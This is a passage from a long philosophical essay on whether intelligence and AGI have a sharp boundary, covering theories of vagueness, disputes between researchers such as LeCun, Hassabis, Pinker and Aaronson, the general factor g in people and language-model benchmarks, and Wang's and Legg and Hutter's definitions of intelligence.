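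Other critics doubt the explanation of our ignorance. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, find it unsatisfactory even assuming that the sharp lines exist. A book chapter also called *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* objects that the explanation doesn't plausibly account for our ignorance throughout a borderline area. A small margin for error could explain why nobody knows about system 612, but we seem equally unable to decide about system 450.

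Williamson's theory also gives limited support to the hope that scientists will discover where intelligence begins. Williamson thinks nobody could discover the line between a heap and a smaller pile the way chemists discovered what makes something water. On his theory, if intelligence is like a heap, it has a boundary that no experiment will find.

### Many possible lines

Supervaluationists think that nobody has settled exactly where the line goes. Suppose we could draw it anywhere between systems 400 and 700 without contradicting anything that competent speakers agree on. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it would be true wherever we drew the line in that range, and false if it would be false wherever we drew it. "System 300 is intelligent" is therefore false. "System 550 is intelligent" is neither true nor false, because it depends on where we draw the line.

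This method has the advantage of accounting for what Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, calls *penumbral connection*. Statements about borderline cases can be connected even if none of them is true or false by itself. For example, we may be unable to decide whether system 550 is intelligent, or whether system 551 is, but "system 550 is intelligent and system 551 is not" is plainly false, since system 551 can do everything system 550 can. Supervaluationists correctly count this statement as false because it is false wherever we draw the line.

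Supervaluationists also accept that some system is the first intelligent one, since that is true wherever we draw the line. But they deny that this is true of any particular system. This is hard to accept. If a detective said that one of ten suspects was guilty, but that it wasn't true of any particular suspect that he was guilty, we would wonder what she meant. Supervaluationists reply that a real boundary would require a particular system to be the first, and they don't believe there is such a boundary. Some admit that this way of talking is odd but think their theory does better overall than its rivals.

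They also have trouble saying where the range begins, because the first borderline system is no easier to identify than the first intelligent one. A start at 400 looks as arbitrary as 612 did. Philosophers call this problem *higher-order vagueness*.

### Degrees of truth

McCarthy denied that "Is this machine intelligent?" was a yes-or-no question, and many people would say that intelligence comes in degrees. Degree theorists go further and say that truth does too, giving each statement a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). In our series, the simplest choice is to make "system *n* is intelligent" true to degree (*n* − 1)/999, which rises from 0 for system 1 to 1 for system 1,000.

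These numbers give a neat explanation of the paradox. On a standard rule devised by the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" is completely true unless B is less true than A, in which case it loses the difference. "System *n* + 1 is not intelligent" is less true than "system *n* is not intelligent" by 1/999. Each step of the argument, "if system *n* is not intelligent, neither is system *n* + 1", is therefore true to degree

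1 − 1/999 ≈ 0.999

We accept each step because it is almost completely true, but 999 losses of 1/999 add up to 1, which takes us from complete truth to complete falsehood.

The trouble comes when we combine statements. Williamson (2016) imagines two piles of sand that match grain for grain, with "this is a heap" half-true of each. On the usual rules, "this is not a heap" is then also half-true, and an "and" statement is as true as its less true part. So "there's a heap on the right and no heap on the left" is half-true, even though the piles are identical. Two copies of a computer program, which engineers make routinely, would raise the same problem if "this is intelligent" were half-true of each.

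The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has a theory in which the degree of an "and" statement does not depend only on the degrees of its parts, so the objection applies to the usual rules for degrees, not to every degree theory. But degree theorists must also explain why a system is intelligent to degree 0.55 rather than 0.54. They have replaced one suspiciously exact line with many, and as Mark Sainsbury complained, "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". It may also be impossible to rank all systems by intelligence, since one may be better at algebra and another at calming a child.

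We can say that some systems are more intelligent than others without accepting any of this. One man can be taller than another even if "he is tall" is always either true or false.

### If nothing is intelligent

In 1979 Peter Unger accepted the original argument. He thought a single grain never turns something into a heap, and concluded that there are no heaps. He used the same reasoning to deny that there are bald men, rich people or children, though he admitted it was useful to talk as if there were. Philosophers call this view *nihilism* about vague words. It would mean that system 1,000 in our series is not intelligent, no matter what it can do.

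The argument works equally well in the other direction. If losing one task never makes an intelligent system unintelligent, and system 1,000 is intelligent, then system 1 is intelligent too. The two arguments can't both be sound, so Unger has to reject the second one's premise that system 1,000 is intelligent. But we have more reason to believe that some things are heaps, and that some people are intelligent, than that one small change can never make a difference.

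Nihilism also doesn't help a critic of AI. If the argument shows that no machine could be intelligent, it shows that no person could be either, since we could make a similar series from a newly fertilised egg to an adult mathematician. Engineers could agree that they would never build an intelligent machine and still try to build a machine that can do everything the mathematician can.

### Inferences that fail

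Philosophers have not agreed on a reply to the paradox, but we can see what is wrong with some common arguments about intelligence without choosing one.

Being unable to say where a line is does not show that there isn't one, though people often argue that it does. We may just not have used the right method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate whether his body mass index is over 30. If that is not decisive, she can look at a chart, and then consider how much of his weight is muscle. Her son is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question. Otherwise he is a *relative* borderline case, doubtful only by the methods used so far. Similarly, detectives once could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins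 have different fingerprints.

People who give up on a question too early can miss its answer. Physicists once asked whether heat was the absence of cold or cold was the absence of heat. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no answer, and many physicists stopped looking for one. In the dispute over GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model did but knew much less about how it did it. Learning more about this might settle some of their disagreement, but it might also leave them arguing about whether the method matters.

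Two things can also differ without a sharp line between them. Night is darker than day even if nobody can say exactly when night begins. System 1,000 can do 999 things that system 1 can't, whether or not there is a first intelligent system between them. Both sides in the dispute about AI can overlook this. An enthusiast might argue that today's chatbots are already intelligent in the way that people are because no sharp line separates the two, while a critic might argue that researchers have nothing special to reproduce because no sharp line separates intelligence from mere computation.

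Defenders of AI make the opposite mistake if they argue that there must be a line because we don't know where it is. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, contrasts two questions that we hesitate to answer: whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy, and whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We hesitate over the planets because we don't know enough. We already know everything relevant about the glass, so Dorr finds it natural to say that ignorance has nothing to do with our reluctance there.

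Williamson would disagree, but he argues from logic and from how words work, not from the mere fact that we hesitate. Science also doesn't always show that there is a definite answer we don't yet know. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, point out that some inexactness in physics cannot be removed, and that people don't usually interpret it as ignorance. For example, many physicists think that a quantum particle may have no exact position.

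Followers of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer take a middle position. They reject some proofs that something exists if the proofs give no example of it. They can deny that no two neighbours differ without concluding that some pair does, because nobody can produce such a pair. They also don't claim to know that there is no line. The chapter that criticises Williamson takes a similar view of borderline cases, in which two people can give conflicting verdicts without either making a mistake. If system 550 is such a case, people who disagree about it may both be reasoning well.

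### When people want different things

Some philosophers think our purposes help decide where a vague word applies. Delia Graff Fara, an epistemicist, thought the sharp boundary moves as our interests change. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the garden will treat two trees of almost the same height as equally tall, because distinguishing them isn't worth the trouble. The boundary is therefore never between the two trees the person is comparing, which is why nobody ever finds it. Diana Raffman thinks instead that we may stop applying a word at any of several places. One person might stop calling ballerinas old at 33 and another at 32, and neither would be wrong.

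In 1956, W. B. Gallie gave a different reason for lasting disagreement when he described *essentially contested concepts* such as art, democracy and social justice. Calling a country democratic is usually praise, and several things can earn it, including elections, equality and citizen participation in government. People who weigh these differently will disagree about which country is more democratic, even if they agree on all the facts. Gallie thought such disputes could be worth having even though no argument would end them.

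He realised that this description might also fit people who were merely confused, so he added two conditions. The people who disagree must accept the authority of an original example from which the concept comes. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to maintain or improve what they admire in that example.

Intelligence meets several of Gallie's conditions. We praise people by calling them intelligent, intelligence has many parts, and everyone in the dispute accepts people as examples of it. But as with the qua problem, two researchers can point to the same person and be interested in different features. They may then have two concepts rather than one contested concept, just as "jade" turned out to name two minerals. It is also unclear whether the competition improves anything, though arguments about chess led researchers to look for abilities that a chess machine lacks.

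Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people define AGI differently because they have different values. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing the patient's body and saying that it is in a good state. In their view, anyone who defines such a concept has to decide what is worth including, and that decision may look technical when it isn't.

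They support this by comparing existing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out much of what people do for their families and friends. The coffee test requires a robot that can act in somebody's kitchen, but the levels that Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues proposed in 2023 exclude physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that exclusion odd, because physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones.

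Another choice is whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter proposed, the machine could be extremely intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging goals would disagree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues connect this choice with what people want from machines. A definition that leaves out this judgement suits a company that wants machines to follow its instructions, but other people might prefer a machine that could object to a bad one.

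This argument affects our series even before anybody draws a line in it, because somebody had to choose the 999 tasks. A company that wants to automate office work and a hospital that wants help with nursing would choose different tasks, and might rank the same systems differently. Both could draw a sharp line and still disagree about which machines were intelligent.

The comparison of definitions shows that people who define AGI make choices, and that values could reasonably influence those choices. It gives weaker support to the claim that people disagree because their values conflict. Morris and her colleagues did not explain why they left out physical tasks, and they may have had practical reasons. Some disagreements are also about unknown facts, such as whether a machine has to work the way a human mind does to achieve the same results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves suggest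 that settling such a question by definition would be bad practice.

They conclude that the people whom AI will affect should have a say in what researchers try to build, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. This is a reasonable way to decide which machines are worth building, but it doesn't follow that citizens should also decide whether a particular machine meets a chosen definition. Hospitals decide how clean an operating theatre must be because they care about infection, but somebody with a microscope has to check whether a particular theatre meets that standard.

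### What each claim requires

Someone who says there is a hidden line should be able to suggest what makes the difference, as chemists eventually could for water. For instance, there might be a mechanism that every clearly intelligent system has, every clearly unintelligent one lacks, and no system can half have. Finding one would be good evidence of a real boundary, though people could still ask whether it was the boundary of intelligence. Someone with no such suggestion can rely on the proof about neighbours, but must then defend classical logic for vague words and admit that the proof gives no reason to expect anyone to find the line.

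Someone who says there is no line needs cases that remain doubtful even when competent judges know all the relevant facts. Disagreement alone is not enough, because the judges may be missing some facts or using the word in different senses. Such cases are currently easier to show for heaps than for AI systems, because we can count every grain in a heap but don't fully understand how AI systems work. Anyone who denies the line also has to say where the proof about neighbours goes wrong, or explain, as supervaluationists do, why its conclusion doesn't amount to a real boundary.

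Anyone who claims that the line depends on purposes or values should say which ones, and show that the verdict changes with them. The best evidence would be two people who agree about everything a system can do and how it does it, but classify it differently because they want it for different things. Drawing a line for a practical purpose is much easier. Two companies can write into a contract that a system counts as intelligent if it passes 800 of the 999 tasks, without discovering anything about intelligence.

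The claim that nothing is intelligent needs the most evidence, because so many things seem to be. Anyone who makes it has to state what intelligence requires and then show that even the clearest examples lack it. This might be possible for a demanding concept such as *general* intelligence, if people turned out to have many separate abilities and no general one. But showing this would take evidence about how people's abilities are related, which an argument about where to draw a line can't provide.

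## Checking the claim that general intelligence does not exist

People who say that general intelligence does not exist usually mean that abilities such as doing algebra, learning a language and planning a journey have no common source, or that they cover too narrow a range to deserve the word "general". They rarely deny that anyone has these abilities. Unlike nihilism about vague words, these are claims about how minds work.

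### Trade-offs between abilities

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She reasons that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds are changing so fast that they are bad at long-term planning. She thinks machines face similar limits.

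This is a good argument against the existence of a single ability ideal for every problem. It is weaker against the idea that abilities have something in common, because abilities can trade off within one mind and still be positively correlated across people. Someone who spends more on a house has less left for a car, yet people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, because some people have more money than others. Similarly, some people might be better than others at both learning and planning. A machine might also avoid the trade-off by running a fast learner and a careful planner side by side.

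### LeCun and Hassabis on being general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made a different case on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He said "we suck" at chess, for example, because people don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, add that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They think evolution fitted people for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

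Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thinks the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess at all, even though they play it imperfectly.

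Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time and memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the fraction. Suppose a problem has 20 yes-or-no facts and a yes-or-no answer. The facts can be combined in about a million (2²⁰) ways, and a rule for answering must give an answer for each combination, so the number of possible rules is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times. Almost all of these rules have no pattern and can be learned only by memorising about a million answers.

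But hardly anyone wants a machine for learning patternless rules. The same reply applies to their use of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method works best on every problem. A method can do badly on patternless problems and still do well on nearly all the problems people care about. The chess example is also weaker than it looks. A family doctor is much worse at heart surgery than a heart surgeon, but that doesn't make the family doctor a specialist.

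LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree mostly about how wide a range counts as general. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the complaint that this is only a dispute about words, and reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe that people are general, they may settle for imitating people. It is reasonable to worry about choosing the wrong goal, but that doesn't imply there is no goal. Goldfeder and colleagues propose one themselves, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. Anyone hoping for AGI would probably be satisfied with that. LeCun did use the word "delusional" on the podcast, but about people who expect AGI within a year or two.

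### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), the first exchange in his blog debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the future of AI. He accepted a definition of intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. But a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, so he concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets".

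Aaronson admitted that he had no definition either, but gave the example of a program that thought exactly as Einstein did, only a thousand times faster. Starting with the physics of 1904, it could discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including world affairs, and that science has to wait for experiments however fast the scientists think. He also doubted that searching a thousand times faster would help much, because there are so many possible theories. Aaronson answered that the program, as a copy of Einstein, would already have his talent for finding promising theories.

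Pinker put his view differently in a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson). He wrote that his complaint about superintelligence "is not a semantic quibble that the word is meaningless", and that anyone could define the word and recognise a superintelligence on meeting one. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can list flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and we have built machines that do each of these, but no single "superpower" explains how they all work. Aaronson noticed the change, since he had understood Pinker to be saying that nobody could recognise a superintelligence.

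Aaronson's best reply was to imagine a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about computers. The sceptic might ask why one device should play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations, as if a single power lay behind them all. Each of these was very hard to achieve, but they turned out to be connected, because a machine can do all of them by manipulating symbols. Superman's powers have no such connection. Neither analogy can show whether human abilities are connected like the computer's or unrelated like Superman's.

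One of Pinker's examples is out of date. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, and he attributed this to GPT-3 being built to extrapolate text. People now routinely use its successors for both. This is some evidence that one method can cover many tasks, though developers also worked hard on the tasks their customers wanted.

Pinker accepts that psychologists can measure something called general intelligence in people. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked why, then, it should make no sense to imagine a machine with more of it. The answer depends on what psychologists have found.

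### Tests without an agreed definition

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they thought intelligence was. Lewis Terman said it was the ability to think abstractly, while Edward Thorndike said it was the power to give good responses from the point of view of truth. Herbert Woodrow called it the capacity to acquire capacity. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986, about two dozen experts gave about two dozen different answers. Reasoning, solving problems and adapting to one's surroundings came up in both years, but neither group agreed on a definition.

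Edwin Boring had suggested a way round the problem in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point that psychologists could extend as they learned more, though people often quote it as a joke or as an admission that testing is circular. It is an operational definition, and the first makers of thermoscopes began in much the same way. The definition would have been useless if every test had ranked people differently.

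But the rankings tend to be similar. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists have since found this pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. They call it the *positive manifold* because the correlations between tests are nearly all positive. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

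### Extracting a general factor

These invented correlations come from four tests taken by a large group of people.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman supposed that each score depends partly on a *general factor*, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to the test. The correlation between a test and *g* is the test's *loading*. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals one loading multiplied by the other. We can therefore work out the loading for vocabulary from three of the correlations:

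(vocabulary loading)² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

The loading is the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. We can check the first loading by using memory in place of puzzles, which again gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64. Real correlations don't fit this exactly, and if they fit badly, one factor is not enough to explain them.

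Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that *g* accounts for. The average of the four squares is 0.435, so *g* accounts for about 44 per cent of all the variation. Many researchers use a slightly different method, *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. Its first component would capture 57 per cent here. Others count only the variation that the tests share, and by that measure *g* accounts for 100 per cent. The same table can thus give three very different percentages, which makes published figures hard to compare.

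According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in real human data. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as memory or reasoning about unfamiliar material, and from chance. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95 in one comparison. Regnault looked for this sort of agreement between thermometers, although single mental tests agree far less well than his air thermometers did.

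The factor also predicts job performance and school grades, though researchers disagree about how well. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022, because they thought earlier reviewers had overcorrected for the lack of performance data on people who were not hired. This reduced the share of variation in job performance that the factor accounts for from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent. A 2015 review by Bettina Roth and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.54, with school grades.

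Some psychologists doubt that intelligence tests measure a fixed property of the mind. Gary Lupyan, whom Scientific American also interviewed, thinks they capture current cultural values and conditions. He points out that many schoolchildren now pass calculus, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, without necessarily being more intelligent than their ancestors. This is a good reason not to treat a score as a measure of inborn ability, but it doesn't explain why children who do well at calculus also tend to do well at vocabulary.

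### Abilities that help one another

The obvious explanation for the correlations is that one thing, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, affects performance on every test. Pinker favours something like this, but he compares *g* with a magazine's overall rating of a car. A car with a powerful engine may also have a good sound system, but knowing this doesn't help us understand how engines work.

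In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that a general factor could appear even if no single cause existed. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In their model, which they called *mutualism*, each mental ability grows towards its own limit, and progress in one helps the others. For example, a child with a good vocabulary can follow arithmetic lessons more easily. For two abilities at levels x₁ and x₂, the growth of the first is:

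growth of x₁ = a·x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·m·x₁x₂/K₁

Here a sets the speed of growth, K₁ is the level the ability would reach by itself, and m is how much the other ability helps. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂. The second ability follows the same rule, so we can solve the two equations together:

x₁ = (K₁ + m·K₂)/(1 − m²)

Suppose m is 0.2. A child whose limits are 100 for both vocabulary and arithmetic ends up at 125 in each. Another child, whose limits are 120 for vocabulary and 100 for arithmetic, ends up at about 146 and 129. The second child finishes ahead in both, even though only the vocabulary limit was higher.

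If the limits vary equally and independently across a population, the final scores will correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is about 0.38. A psychologist who tested these children on many such abilities would find a general factor, even though the model contains no general ability.

There is some direct evidence for mutualism. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported testing teenagers and young adults twice. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. But abilities could help one another and also have a common cause. Godfrey Thomson proposed a third explanation in 1916, that each test draws on many small mental processes and different tests happen to use some of the same ones. All three explanations can produce similar correlations, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone which is right.

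### Factors in AI models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis on AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of mental tests. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests. Krakauer reports that they found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores.

Later studies got similar results from different tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 tasks from one large collection, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Krakauer could use only five benchmarks because few models had scores on more.

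| Study | Models | First factor's or component's share |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% of all variation |
| Kearns | A large leaderboard sample | 72% of shared variation |
| Zhu | 96, some of them one model on different settings | 74.5% of shared variation |

Researchers disagree more about how many further factors there are. Zhu mentions one study that found three and another that found eight, and explains that the number depends on the statistical rule as well as the data. Zhu's own analysis retained only one. But when Zhu predicted scores on the work benchmarks from scores on the other benchmarks, a single average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation and three factors for 81 per cent. The improvement appeared only with some methods of prediction, but it suggests that a single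 number leaves something out.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its position on the scale. This lets researchers compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have reached the top of an old benchmark.

Anyone can reduce a set of scores to one number, so the index is useful only if it predicts the separate scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it predicts them very well. In a related analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

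### Size, date and training data

These correlations should be interpreted cautiously because the models differ so much in age. If we tested children between four and sixteen together, those with bigger feet would tend to have larger vocabularies, and a general factor would mostly reflect age. Likewise, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

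Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Controlling for release date reduced the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the data were consistent with no reduction. In Krakauer's data the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects a model's number of parameters, or adjustable values. Controlling for this number reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a more elaborate analysis that controlled for size and also rescaled the scores, the dominant factor split into factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. But rescaling without controlling for size gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the rescaling seems to have caused most of the split. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling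 made the first factor more dominant. Size and date therefore explain part of the general factor, but probably not all of it.

Training data could explain some of the rest. Language models learn from much the same internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks other people will use. A developer with more money can buy better data for mathematics, programming and medicine, so its models' scores in all three could rise together even if learning one subject did not help with the others. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor was better evidence of achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, than of intelligence.

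Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" explanation, developers have to improve each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI found a weak second component that fits the contingent explanation slightly better. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall level would suggest on tasks that require using a computer over many steps, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which matched the company's apparent priorities.

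Krakauer sees signs that models are becoming more specialised. The first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. Each group had only seven models, so the drop may be due to chance.

He also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as trade-offs like the ones Gopnik describes. But removing a component on which five tests load about equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. His average was −0.24, so it is not evidence of trade-offs. The positive correlations that remained between school arithmetic and programming, and between competition mathematics and advanced science, are more informative.

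### What a common factor can show

A general factor describes how individuals differ, but most of what AI researchers want to reproduce may be what people have in common. Almost every child learns to talk, recognise faces and cross a cluttered room. These abilities therefore add little to the differences from which psychologists calculate *g*, yet reproducing them in machines took engineers decades. If everyone became equally good at every test, the general factor would disappear, though nobody would have become less intelligent. The absence of a general factor would therefore not show that there was nothing to replicate.

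We also can't assume that a factor found in people applies to machines. Pinker points out that by the 1970s, a few lines of code could recall longer strings of digits than any person. Among people, a good memory for digits tends to go with other abilities, but we could not infer from those programs' recall whether they could learn a language. This is a strong reply to Constantin, because extending the human scale to machines assumes that their abilities vary together as ours do. Today's language models have a general factor of their own, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause as the human one.

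The evidence counts most clearly against the view that human abilities are unrelated, because if they were, people's test scores would not correlate as they do. It does not settle whether a single mechanism produces *g*. If one does, researchers could look for it and build it, but if abilities instead strengthen one another, as mutualism holds, they would need to build several abilities that can do so.

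Experiments could help settle this for machines, because developers can change a model in ways that nobody could change a person. They could train a model on one kind of task and then test it on an unusual task that wasn't in its training. Epoch AI suggests a similar check of whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data.

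## Using working definitions and tests of intelligence

People can aim at a goal if they can tell which of two attempts came closer to it. So a critic who says that AI researchers cannot aim at intelligence implies that they have no sound way to tell which of two machines is closer to it. Several researchers have written working definitions to make that comparison possible.

Wang thinks every AI researcher has a working definition, even those who consider discussing definitions a waste of time, because their choices about what to build and how to evaluate it reveal one. He contrasts this with a dictionary definition, which reports how people already use a word. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That helps a journal editor decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but it doesn't help guide a new project.

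### What Wang asks of a definition

Wang applies Carnap's four requirements to intelligence. To be similar to the everyday concept, a definition must apply to an ordinary person, but it must not depend on features that only people have, since that would rule out intelligent machines. To be exact, it must avoid equally vague words such as "mind" and "wisdom", and if intelligence comes in degrees, it should help us determine the degree. To be fruitful, it should help a designer decide which features of the human mind to reproduce. To be simple, it should pick out a few features that explain many others.

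Wang's own definition of intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He requires the system to be finite, to work in real time, and to accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A doctor in an emergency department meets all three requirements, because she can think about only so much at once, patients arrive while she is busy, and some have conditions she has never seen. Wang counts her attempts to learn from experience as adaptation even if the future differs so much from the past that they make things worse. He considers a fixed ability the opposite of intelligence, so on his view a program that always sorts lists perfectly has no intelligence.

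Wang used this definition to design a reasoning system called NARS, which divides its limited time among its tasks and revises its beliefs as evidence arrives. The definition also ruled out some approaches, such as relying on a ready-made procedure for each type of problem. It therefore gives researchers a goal, but it has no scale, so it is better for distinguishing adaptive systems from fixed ones than for ranking adaptive systems.

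### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter prioritised exactness. They collected dozens of informal definitions, summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that summary mathematically.

In their framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess.

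Agents that succeed at different speeds are harder to compare. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid choosing a cut-off, so they considered only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. They write V for the total reward that an agent can expect in a particular environment.

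They then have to combine the results from infinitely many environments, which they cannot weight equally. They use Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity, K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's intelligence is the sum

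Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

taken over every environment that a computer program can describe and that meets the limit on rewards.

The formula gives some sensible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, while a simple program that remembers which actions paid off gets a higher one. But nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and randomness illustrates this. We cannot prove by testing that a sequence of digits is random, because we can check it for many patterns but never for all of them. If "random" just meant passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical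 approximation because they believed the field could not measure progress reliably without a more precise definition.

Wang objects that the formula ignores resources. An agent with unlimited computing power could get a top score by working through every possibility, which most people would not consider intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. A small example shows how much an agent's score depends on the weights.

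### One formula, two rankings

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Market | 6 | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Their scores are:

A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/64 ≈ 0.241

B: 0.5/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64 ≈ 0.195

A is ahead, although it does better only in the coin game. Suppose we use a different reference machine, on which the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the coin game takes 4. A's score falls to 0.109 and B's rises to 0.270, so B is now ahead even though neither agent has changed.

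Legg and Hutter say that K is "nearly independent" of the reference machine because a program can make one machine imitate another, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. They expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. A few extra bits hardly matter when compressing a long book, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. The problem is worst for the simplest environments, which have the most weight.

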